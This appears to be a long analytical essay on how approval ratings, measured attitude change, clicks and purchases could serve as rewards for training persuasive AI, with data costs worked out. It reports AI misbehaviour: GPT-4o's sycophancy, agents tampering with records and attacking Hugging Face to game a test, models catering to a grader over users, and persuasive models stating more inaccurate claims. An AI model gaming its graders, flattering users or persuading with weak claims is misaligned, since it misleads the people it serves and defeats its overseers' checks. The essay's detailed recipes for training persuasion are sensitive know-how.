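OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. They included changes to how the model used memory and more recent data, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because they can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's first, less detailed explanation,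 quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that too much focus on short-term feedback had led to replies that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial could hardly have exposed the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to collect. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' response. Afterwards the company promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions and treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release. *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, who thought that "including thumbs up data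 at all is risky".

The episode is hard to interpret as evidence about ratings because OpenAI doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from the effects of the other changes. Its account also contains no measurement of what users came to believe. Encouraging someone's anger is a form of influence, but it pushes people further in the direction they were already going. Barnes predicted much the same in 2021 about systems that companies train on naive customer feedback.

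### Models that pursue the score

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in three lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that the problem will get worse as models improve. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, whether the model did the task or fooled the judge. According to the summary that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published with the lectures, this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate humans to get them. Penalising cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

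Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one of Christiano's examples, in which AI agents tampered with records and attacked the platform Hugging Face to get a good mark on a cybersecurity test. These agents cheated on a computer system, but the same tendency would lead them to manipulate a human judge if that were the easier way to score. It may become easier, because Christiano expects AI research to become "extremely hard" for people to follow before long, and a judge who can't follow the work has to rely on how convincing it seems. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that he told reporters in October that RLHF "will probably break down at some point".

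A study that OpenAI published in July 2026, with related work by the research group Apollo Research, supports the first part of the argument. 钟 (2026) describes the method in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168. The researchers trained two copies of a model on documents that made opposite claims about which style of code the grader preferred. The difference in how often the copies used a style showed how much their beliefs about the grader affected them. They repeated this with snapshots from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, before any safety training.

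When the grader's preference in the documents conflicted with a user's or a developer's, later snapshots sided with the grader more. There was no such trend when the user's preference conflicted with the developer's. In one case, a model that had to produce a random odd number answered 4 because it had found leftover data suggesting that the grader rewarded even numbers. These models were catering to a judge's known taste, which is closer to the flattery in GPT-4o than to changing anyone's mind, though working out what a judge wants is a natural first step towards manipulating one.

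There is also evidence that developers can suppress score-seeking behaviour. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured how often models cheated in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time, though models from several other companies had rates above 10%. Low rates of cheating on tasks are encouraging, but we can't infer from them whether the same models would mislead a human rater. A model sensitive to its grader might also behave well because it detects that the test rewards honesty.

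In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) lists ways in which a score-seeking model might be less dangerous than Christiano fears. For instance, it might stop once it has its reward, or avoid cheating because the risk is too high. The first possibility bears on whether such a model would try to take over, but it doesn't affect the claim about judges, because a model that stops after getting its score still had a reason to fool the person awarding it.

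Patel (2026), in the introduction to the podcast *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that better judges will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, also blames sycophancy on imperfect measures such as user approval. He recommends simpler measures that are harder to game and models limited to narrow fields. A company that wanted to train persuasion would have trouble following this advice, because there is no simple measure of whether someone has changed their mind.

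Christiano's warning complicates the sceptical argument about persuasion. If RLHF breaks down because raters can no longer tell good work from convincing work, their approval will have become a stronger reward for influence, at least over the raters themselves.

### How much persuasion approval can teach

A company with enough users can collect so many approval ratings that noise doesn't limit their use as a reward. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had rated one reply each week, OpenAI would have received 500,000 ratings a week. Measuring the difference between two model versions' thumbs-up rates with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 ratings per version, so OpenAI could have made a dozen such comparisons a week without paying raters. One comparison of two persuaders using Barnes's paid chats would cost about $5,300.

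Bias is the larger obstacle. For example, users might give a thumbs-up to 75% of replies that agree with them, 80% of replies that change their mind, and 30% of replies that try to change their mind and fail. A model that succeeds with probability s would then get a thumbs-up on a fraction 0.3 + 0.5s of its attempts, which is better than it would get by agreeing only if s is above 0.9. If it improved from changing one mind in five to two in five, its approval would rise from 40% to 50%, still far below the 75% for agreeing. Training would therefore push the model toward agreement long before it became good at persuading.

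The numbers are invented, but a similar trap exists wherever people dislike contradiction more than they enjoy learning. It disappears when people have no opinion for the model to agree with. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment had no view about the passage, so the model could win their approval only by convincing them. Like a measured change of belief, their approval had no built-in limit at human-level persuasion.

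The sceptics' third premise, that approval is a poor substitute for a persuasion reward, is therefore right about settled opinions but much weaker elsewhere. People ask chatbots about many things they have no view on and can't easily check, such as an unfamiliar illness or a war in a country they know little about. Ratings of those answers can reward influence over what people believe, so Kerry's claim that the missing reward has been in use all along is most plausible here.

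A developer training persuasion on purpose could also decide in advance which side the model must argue, so that it couldn't choose to agree with the rater. Raters would then compare two arguments for the same conclusion and pick the more convincing one. But people can admire an argument without changing their opinion, and they may be poor judges of what would persuade someone else. Training the reward model on measured attitudes instead of ratings avoids relying on their judgement of the argument, though the developer would have to pay to find out what people believe.

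## Measured attitude change as the reward

A developer can reward persuasion itself by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation and basing the model's reward on the difference. The largest test of this idea is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), which measured how persuasive 19 models were across 707 political issues and also used the measurements to try to make models more persuasive.

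### From a conversation to a number

All three experiments followed the same plan. The participants were adults in the UK whom the researchers recruited and paid through the website Prolific. The total of 76,977 counts people again if they came back for a later experiment, and 42,357 different people took part. A typical participant went through these steps:

1. A computer picked a policy at random, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more as a result.
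2. The participant answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second answer and averaged the three. The participant also explained their view in writing.
3. The computer picked a model at random and gave it one of eight sets of instructions for persuading the participant to support the policy. People in the control group chatted with a model about something unrelated, such as cats or iPhones.
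4. The participant and the model talked for between two and ten turns. People could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
5. The participant answered the same three questions again.

If the control group finished at an average of 60 and the people who talked to a persuader finished at 69, the persuader's effect was 9 percentage points.

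That subtraction works for groups, but training needs a score for each conversation, and nobody can know what a particular person would have said after chatting about cats instead. To pick out successful conversations, the researchers estimated that answer from the person's starting attitude and other details, such as age, party and confidence. If the estimate was 55 and the person finished at 70, the conversation counts as a 15-point success. Some of those points may have nothing to do with the model, because people's answers to the same question vary from one moment to the next.

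### Copying the successes

One way to use these scores is to select examples for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make it more likely to write what the examples contain. The researchers dropped the conversations held by the weakest models. From the rest, they kept the quarter in which people's attitudes had moved furthest beyond the estimate. They trained two openly available versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 9,270 of these conversations.

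Imitation added only 0.26 points to the models' average effect, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Noise is a likely reason. People's final answers varied around the estimate with a standard deviation of roughly 15 points. If the true quality of the conversations varied with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the top quarter would look about 19 points better than average, but almost all of that difference would come from luck in who the listener was. The chosen conversations would really be about 0.3 points better, so training on them would be nearly the same as training on a random sample.

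### Choosing among candidate replies

A reward model worked better. The researchers made one by training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, including unsuccessful ones. The model learned to predict how persuasive a whole conversation would be, given only its first turn, its first two turns, and so on. This turns one survey result into feedback on every turn, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned to estimate the winner from any position.

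The reward model also had to predict the participant's next message, whether the participant would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument quality and empathy. The researchers added these predictions only to keep the model from fitting noise in the data.

In a live conversation, the persuader wrote 12 possible replies at each turn, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. The reward model only selected among replies the persuader could already write and never changed the persuader's parameters, so this was not reinforcement learning.

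The table gives the effects in percentage points. The researchers could not use imitation on the companies' closed models, and the figures for those models come from the third experiment.

| Persuader | Unmodified | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.93 | 6.72 | 8.97 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 7.64 | 7.81 | 9.76 | 9.93 |
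| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.62 | – | 8.89 | – |
| Grok-3 | 9.05 | – | 9.66 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.51 | – | 11.78 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.76 | – | 12.74 | – |

The headline gain of 51% comes from the smallest model, where post-training raised the effect from 5.93 to 8.97 points. This made a model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Across the two Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. It added much less to the companies' models, with no measurable gain in the second experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in the third. Across both experiments, it added an average of 0.63 points to an effect of 9.8.

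That drop could be an early sign of the plateau that sceptics predict, but the researchers suggest that heavily trained models write more similar candidates, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. Filtering is also a weak way to use a reward. If the persuasiveness of a model's candidates follows a bell curve, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is only 3.2 above it. Reinforcement learning can keep moving the whole curve. The reward model also had to choose among replies to a single set of instructions, and the researchers think it would have done better choosing between strategies as well.

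Stronger optimisation would also exploit the reward model's mistakes more, as Gao and colleagues found with reward models for approval. The experiments therefore show that measured attitudes contain enough information to improve a persuader, but not where the gains from reinforcement learning on those attitudes would level off.

### Gains that needed no persuasion reward

Some of the largest gains in the study came from other sources. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.60, a 27% gain. Some instructions based on psychological theories of persuasion did worse than the plain instruction. Telling models to draw out people's own views before arguing reduced the effect by 1.53 points, and telling them to appeal to people's moral values reduced it by 0.78 points. Having them tell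 stories or point out that other people supported the policy made almost no difference.

Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points. The researchers tried several methods, such as giving the persuader the participant's age, party and reasons for their view, and none added as much as a full point. This is reassuring to people worried about political messages tailored to each voter, but it also helps a developer training a persuader. If the same replies work on most people, a conversation with one person provides useful information about how to persuade the next.

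Larger models were more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with an extra 1.59 points, or 1.83 points among models that the researchers had given identical chat training. They found no reliable trend among the companies' own models, whose post-training differs in ways outsiders can't see.

OpenAI's ordinary post-training seems to have mattered more than any of these. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two are the same size. Based on the trend across all models, scale would have to increase more than a hundredfold to produce the same gain.

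The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in those seven months. Training on approval may have contributed, since the March version came out shortly before the sycophantic update of April 2025, but so may training that improved the model's command of facts. If OpenAI was not trying to make the model persuasive, the gap in persuasiveness between the versions is evidence against the sceptics' fifth premise, that training for other purposes does little to improve persuasion.

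### More claims, fewer of them true

The successful methods all tended to make models state more facts. The researchers extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion. The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise.

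Extra claims probably explain only a small part of the reward model's effect. It led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points they gained. The reward model must also have selected for something else, perhaps the relevance of the facts or the way the models presented them.

The researchers then had a model with web search rate the accuracy of every claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. It scored 81% of the claims above 50, but the share was lower where persuasion was stronger:

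- With the reward model, the share of accurate claims from the Llama models fell by 2.2 percentage points.
- Instructions to use facts cut the March GPT-4o's share from 78% to 62%.
- The March version's share was 12.5 percentage points lower than the August version's.

The researchers also used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions and training behind each one. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who had initially disagreed, the shift was 26.1 points. About 30% of the claims in these conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

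The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from false claims. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence, it made more inaccurate claims but was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that a model trying to cite as many facts as possible may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

Rewarding attitude change doesn't prevent this. Someone nine minutes into a conversation can't easily tell a real statistic from an invented one, so the model gets the same reward for either. This is a bias if the developer wants people to end up with well-founded beliefs, and more data will not remove it. If the developer only wants to change minds, a false claim that convinces someone is a success, and the survey records it correctly.

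### What noise costs

Noise is easier to deal with, because a developer can work out how much data it takes to overcome it. Suppose that one persuader is truly 1 point better than another. To find out which is better, the developer needs this many conversations with each:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the true difference. The 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference between two equally good persuaders to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. If σ is 20 points, as assumed in the earlier example, n is 2 × 7.84 × 400, or about 6,300.

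We can estimate the cost of this comparison using figures from a later contest between models and human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a median conversation of 14 minutes and pay of £12 an hour for members of the public who acted as persuaders. If listeners earned the same, each conversation would cost £2.80 and the whole comparison about £35,000.

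The standard errors in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imply a spread of about 15.3 points after adjusting for people's starting attitudes, which account for much of the variation in their final answers. A spread of 20 points is therefore too pessimistic. With the smaller spread, the developer needs about 3,700 conversations with each persuader, at a total cost of about £20,600. The next table applies the same calculation to other differences.

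| True difference | Example of a gain this size | Conversations with each persuader | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 pp | March 2025 GPT-4o over August 2024 GPT-4o | 300 | £1,700 |
| 2.29 pp | Instructions to use facts over the plain instruction | 700 | £3,900 |
| 1.00 pp | | 3,700 | £20,600 |
| 0.43 pp | Personalised replies over general ones | 19,900 | £111,000 |
| 0.10 pp | | 367,000 | £2.1 million |

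A developer who insisted on a conclusive result from every comparison before making the next change could find large improvements with little data, but would soon need more data than they could collect to find the small ones.

Reinforcement learning can work even when single comparisons are unreliable. If two persuaders differ by 1 point and each has one conversation, the better one will get the higher score only about 51.8% of the time, so a single pair gives almost no information about which is better. But a model that shifted very slightly towards the winner of each pair would, after a million pairs, have made about 37,000 more shifts in the right direction than in the wrong one.

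Each conversation can also provide evidence about several questions at once. In the third experiment, the researchers used the same 17,800 or so conversations to compare four models, eight sets of instructions, personalised and general replies, and filtered and unfiltered replies. They could do this because the computer had varied these features independently. Training pools data in a similar way across many more features.

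Five million conversations would be roughly the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run and 89 times the number the researchers used to train their reward model. They would cost about £14 million, which a large AI company could afford. The company could also collect them in batches and retrain the reward model on conversations with each new version of the persuader, which would make it harder for the persuader to keep exploiting the same errors.

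Finding enough people might be harder than finding the money. Five million conversations would mean 118 for every person who took part in the three experiments, and by the end those people would have had far more practice at resisting chatbots than the general public. If each person were limited to 20 conversations, the company would need 250,000 people. The price doesn't include recruitment fees or the cost of running the models.

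A belief-change reward is therefore expensive compared with a proof checker, as the sceptics say, but the expense doesn't set a fixed limit on how persuasive a model can become. A company with a fixed budget would stop training when the next small improvement cost more than it was worth, and a richer company could continue.

### What delay costs

A developer who wants people to stay persuaded has to measure their attitudes again later. The researchers did this a month after the first experiment, with people who had talked to GPT-4o. The effect had fallen from 8.99 to 3.75 points in one group of conversations (42% remained) and from 8.80 to 3.17 points in the other (36% remained).

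If every effect shrinks to a fraction f of its original size, so does the difference between two persuaders, and the developer needs 1/f² times as many conversations to detect it. When 42% of the effect remains, that is about 6 times as many. The later measurement was also noisier, probably because people's opinions had shifted for other reasons during the month. With both the smaller effect and the added noise, the developer would need about 14 times as many conversations.

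Measuring over longer periods could become very expensive. If only 15% of an effect remained after several months, the shrinkage alone would require about 44 times as much data. Detecting a difference that was originally 1 point would then cost more than £900,000, and the £14 million training run would cost about £620 million. These figures assume that everyone answers the follow-up survey, which never happens.

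Training on immediate answers, with a few follow-ups to check that the gains last, would save money. This works well if the persuaders who do best at first also do best later, but one result from the first experiment suggests they may not. Some participants read a 200-word message by GPT-4o instead of talking to it. Immediately afterwards, conversation had an effect of 8.80 points and the written message 6.05. A month later the figures were 3.17 and 3.00.

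The later figures are uncertain, so conversation may have kept a small lead, but the immediate survey greatly exaggerated its lasting advantage. For a developer who wants lasting persuasion, an immediate survey is therefore a biased as well as noisy reward, because it includes the part of the effect that fades. The follow-up covered only the first experiment, before the reward model existed, so it doesn't show whether the reward model's gains lasted.

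### Whether people report what they believe

The answers may also be biased. After a long and friendly argument from a chatbot, people may report more agreement than they feel, out of politeness or because they have guessed what the researchers are looking for. The control group can't correct for this, because nobody was trying to persuade the people who chatted about cats. People who have just written down their reasons for a view may instead report less change than they feel, to avoid seeming inconsistent.

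Several pieces of evidence suggest that much of the change was real. More than a third of it remained a month later, when people no longer had a chatbot to be polite to, although some may have remembered and repeated their earlier answers. Because one of the three questions ran in the opposite direction, people who agreed with everything would not have looked fully persuaded. Models can also influence what people do. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children. This rules out the idea that AI persuasion consists only of polite answers, but because the task was different, it can't show that any particular survey answer was honest.

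A bias that affects every persuader equally would do little harm to training. If politeness always adds 3 points, it cancels out when two persuaders are compared. The bias does harm when politeness raises one persuader's score more than another's. Suppose A changes people's real opinions by 8 points and gains 2 more from politeness, while B changes them by 7 and gains 4 more. A then scores 10 on the survey and B scores 11. With 3,700 conversations each, the developer has about an 80% chance of wrongly concluding that B is better, and with ten times as many, the developer is almost certain to. Training on the survey would then push the model towards B's style.

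A model could also raise its score by driving away the people it had failed to persuade. In the third experiment, 4.5% of the people assigned to Grok-3 left without giving a final answer, compared with 2.0% of the control group. If mostly annoyed people leave, the average attitude change among those who stay will overstate how persuasive the model is. The researchers tested for this by counting everyone who left as not having changed their mind. The results barely changed, with the reward model's benefit to the Llama models falling from 2.32 to 2.22 points. A developer could build the same rule into the reward, which would remove most of the incentive to drive people away.

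Unlike noise, the survey scale limits how high the reward can go. In the third experiment, participants who talked to models instructed to use facts finished at an average of 74.5 out of 100, so no persuader could raise that average by more than 25.5 points on those issues. The developer could create more room by choosing positions that almost everyone rejects at the start, but moving a slider would still have no consequences for the participant. A model could become extremely good at getting people to move the slider without learning how to change a decision that matters to them.

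## Clicks, purchases and other behaviour as the reward

Buying a sofa or signing a petition under one's own name has consequences, unlike answering a survey. Businesses also record huge numbers of these actions in their ordinary work, without paying anyone to answer questions. Advertising companies have published the most about training language models on these records.

### Turning clicks into a reward

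Meta, which owns Facebook, offers advertisers a tool called Text Generation. An advertiser writes the text of an ad, a language model suggests other versions, and the advertiser picks up to five to run. The first model behind the tool, released in November 2023, had learned by imitating example ads. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how Meta trained a new model, AdLlama, on clicks:

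1. Advertisers had already been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image, title and target audience. The researchers collected texts that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times.
2. They compared pairs of texts from the same ad and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (the share of views that lead to a click) as the winner. This gave them about 7 million pairs.
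3. They trained a reward model on the pairs, using the same formula that turns raters' preferences into scores.
4. Reinforcement learning then trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write texts that scored well. The reward included a penalty for length, because the model tended to write longer and longer ads.

Each label therefore reflects the decisions of thousands of people instead of one rater's opinion. Still, the reward model picked the winner in only about 57% of new pairs, when chance would give 50%. Noise in the labels could explain much of this low accuracy. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, and Facebook shows each 2,000 times. The better text will get more clicks only about 64% of the time. A reward model that picked the better text 75% of the time would then match the labels only 57% of the time. Many texts had more than 2,000 views, so the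 real labels were probably more reliable.

The labels may also be somewhat biased. Meta's testing tool was optimizing for the best text while it collected the data. If it showed different versions to different kinds of people, part of the difference in clicks came from the audience rather than the text.

The researchers also ran into overoptimisation. The reward model's score kept rising, but after a certain amount of training the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, the researchers used a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data.

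### What the live test found

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to use either AdLlama or a model of the same size trained only by imitation. The advertisers created about 640,000 versions of their ads. After adjusting for differences between advertisers, Jiang and colleagues found that AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

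Better writing may not account for all of the increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, and Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so having more versions to choose from could have raised the click rate by itself. The test also compared AdLlama with another model, so it doesn't show how AdLlama would do against a professional copywriter.

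A click shows that an ad interested someone enough to look further. Clicks are plentiful, but they are a shallow measure of persuasion because a click counts the same whether the ad described its offer clearly or withheld a detail that people wanted to know.

This method could produce larger gains than AdLlama's. AdLlama was trained in a single round on old ads, all written by people. Meta could instead train it repeatedly on the results of its own ads, much as AlphaGo Zero kept generating new games to learn from as it improved. Jiang and colleagues suggest doing this, partly because the model might discover kinds of ads that nobody had tried.

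### Why purchases are harder to learn from

Advertisers want sales more than clicks. Meta's researchers used clicks because purchases are much rarer, which makes the purchase rate a far noisier measure.

Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, show how severe the problem is by analysing 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms spent a total of $2.8 million on online ads. Their 2013 working paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, describes a typical retail campaign that costs $0.14 per person and lasts two weeks. In that time the average person spends $7 with the retailer, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. If half of each sale is gross profit, the ads have to raise sales by $0.28 per person to break even and by $0.35 to earn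 a 25% return.

If a million people see the ads and another million don't, the standard error of the difference in their average spending is 75 × √(2/1,000,000), or about 11 cents. This is precise enough to detect a 35-cent effect, but not to show that the campaign was worth the money, because breaking even and earning 25% differ by only 7 cents per person. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the retailer would need 18 million people in each group.

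The real experiments had the same problem. The median confidence interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a campaign that appeared to break even might have lost or gained half of what it cost. Lewis and Rao calculated that only three of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even.

Clicks avoid most of this noise because people can't click on an ad they haven't seen, whereas they often buy from large retailers without seeing an ad. The next table shows how much data a developer would need to detect a 6.7% improvement, the size of AdLlama's gain, with each of three rewards. It assumes that 2% of clicks lead to a purchase.

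| Reward | Starting level | Data needed for each version of the ad |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3.1% of views | 113,000 views |
| Purchases that follow a click | 0.062% of views | 5.8 million views |
| Extra sales caused by the ad | $0.35 per person | 160 million people |

Counting purchases that follow a click is a compromise, but it introduces bias. It credits the ad with purchases that people would have made anyway, and it misses purchases in shops, where the retailers in these experiments made most of their sales.

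A company also can't avoid the problem just by collecting more purchase records, because advertisers aim their ads at people who are already likely to buy. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. Suppose 5% of people would buy the product without seeing the ad, and the people chosen to see it were already a tenth more likely to buy than everyone else. Even if the ad did nothing, comparing the two groups would show an effect about 30 times larger than the break-even effect. Showing the ad to a random selection of people removes this bias, but then the developer needs the enormous samples in the last row of the table.

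These numbers come from ads that cost a few cents per person, and the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. If a conversation with a chatbot made ten times as much difference to sales as a banner ad, a developer could compare two chatbots with a hundredth as many people. Lewis and Rao also caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. Noise in purchases therefore makes some kinds of persuasion very expensive to measure, but the expense is manageable for others.

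### Training on predicted purchases

Some developers now use predicted purchases as a training reward. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the Chinese search company Baidu uses to write ads. Its reward model predicts both clicks and conversions (purchases or other actions that the advertiser wants). The two predictions share part of a network, so training on the many clicks can improve predictions of the rarer conversions. Reinforcement learning then rewards text for quality, variety and a high predicted conversion rate.

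In a live test, the share of ad views that led to a click and then a conversion was 9.19% higher with reinforcement learning than with Baidu's older system. A model trained to imitate selected ads, including some with high click rates, had achieved a 5.25% gain. If the two figures are comparable, reinforcement learning raised the share about 3.7% above the level imitation had reached.

The researchers also trained versions with parts of the reward missing. When they rewarded only length and format, the predicted conversion rate was 0.128%. Adding the conversion reward raised it to 0.450%, but the score for accuracy, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658, and the ads became much more repetitive. The full system, which also rewarded accuracy and variety, had a predicted rate of 0.203%, losing more than three-quarters of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may not have been real,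 since the 0.450% came from the same kind of prediction that the model was learning to exploit.

*Interactor* (2026) trains a model to revise search ads over several turns, and the reward includes an estimated click rate. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) uses a ranking model trained on randomised experiments to guide the writing, then chooses the winning text by running a new experiment on real audiences. This final experiment limits the harm from overoptimisation, because a text that scores well only on the ranking model will lose in the test with real people.

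### When attitudes and actions come apart

A developer who finds behaviour too expensive to measure might train on attitudes instead, hoping that whatever changes more minds will also produce more action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this is true in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults.

The researchers gave each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. Most participants then talked for about seven minutes with a leading AI model instructed to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to a model about a neutral topic. Afterwards, participants rated their support for the petition and could visit a separate website to sign it with their name and email address. The researchers counted only people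 who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation behind the petition 4.9 percentage points more of a bonus payment, or about 8p each.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also got the most signatures. In the first experiment they compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second they compared eight persuasion strategies, and it was 0.18. A correlation of 1 would mean the two effects rose together perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With so few points, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from roughly −0.47 to 0.55 in the first experiment and from −0.60 to 0.79 in the second. The experiments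 found no evidence of a relationship, but they can't rule out a fairly strong one.

The results for individual strategies are more informative. In the first experiment, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a random selection of other persuasive instructions. The effects on signing were almost the same, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, facts about the issue did best on attitudes and worst on signing:

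| Strategy | Increase in signing |
|---|---|
| Any mixture of the other seven strategies, chosen by the model | 23.7 pp |
| Helping people plan when and how to act | 21.2 pp |
| Asking for gradually larger commitments | 20.6 pp |
| Giving facts about the issue | 16.2 pp |

The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among people who did. Someone who already wants to protect trees needs a reason to sign the petition now more than they need new facts about trees.

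A model trained to change attitudes could therefore learn a strategy that is less effective at changing behaviour. A developer who chose between these eight strategies by measuring attitudes would pick facts about the issue, and the signing rate would be 7.5 points lower than with the best strategy. Reinforcement learning could widen the gap by making the model rely more on facts. Training on attitudes would still be partly useful, since even the worst strategy for signing produced a large effect. A model trained on signatures could instead learn to mobilise supporters without learning to win over opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the difference between attitudes and behaviour in their later fundraising contest by telling the AI to explain what a donation would achieve.

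The experiments also show that behaviour is sometimes common enough to measure. Signing is a yes-or-no outcome, so its standard deviation can't exceed 50 points, and a developer could detect the 7.5-point gap with at most 700 conversations per strategy. Paying people £12 an hour for the time they spent talking would cost about £2,000. But these actions were easy, and the researchers had paid the participants for their attention. Persuading someone to get vaccinated would be harder, and the effect might not last. In the fundraising contest, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

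### Who has the data

Meta and Baidu can record what people do after seeing an ad, and Facebook can also link ads to purchases on other websites and some purchases in shops. Retailers record their own sales. Political campaigns can measure donations and, in some countries, turnout, but the secret ballot prevents them from finding out how any individual voted.

At least one company has trained a conversational model on commercial outcomes. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales chatbot that learned from 4.6 million conversations between buyers and sellers. About 17% of these conversations had a record of what happened afterwards. The company first trained the model to imitate the seller's side of conversations. It then built 190,000 pairs of seller messages from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred message came before a booking, a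 sales lead or a stated intention to buy, and the other came before the customer stalled or left.

This method gives the model feedback on single messages, which helps with credit assignment, but it is prone to the bias that Lewis and Rao warn about. A customer who has already decided to buy will make almost any message look successful. Matching the conversations reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because two customers can write similar things and have very different intentions.

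Tannenbaum reports a trial of the chatbot Javo on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors between May and September 2026. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no chatbot. Among visitors who used the chat, Javo converted 21.6% more into buyers or sales leads than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did with the same tools.

These results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study reports no registration or outside statistical review. Some figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo's revenue per visitor was 16.9% higher than GPT-5.2's, which implies that adding GPT-5.2 to a website reduced revenue by about 6%. Only 8% of visitors used either chatbot, and everyone else saw the same website. If orders were the same size, that 8% would have had to bring in more than three-quarters of the revenue to produce such a difference.

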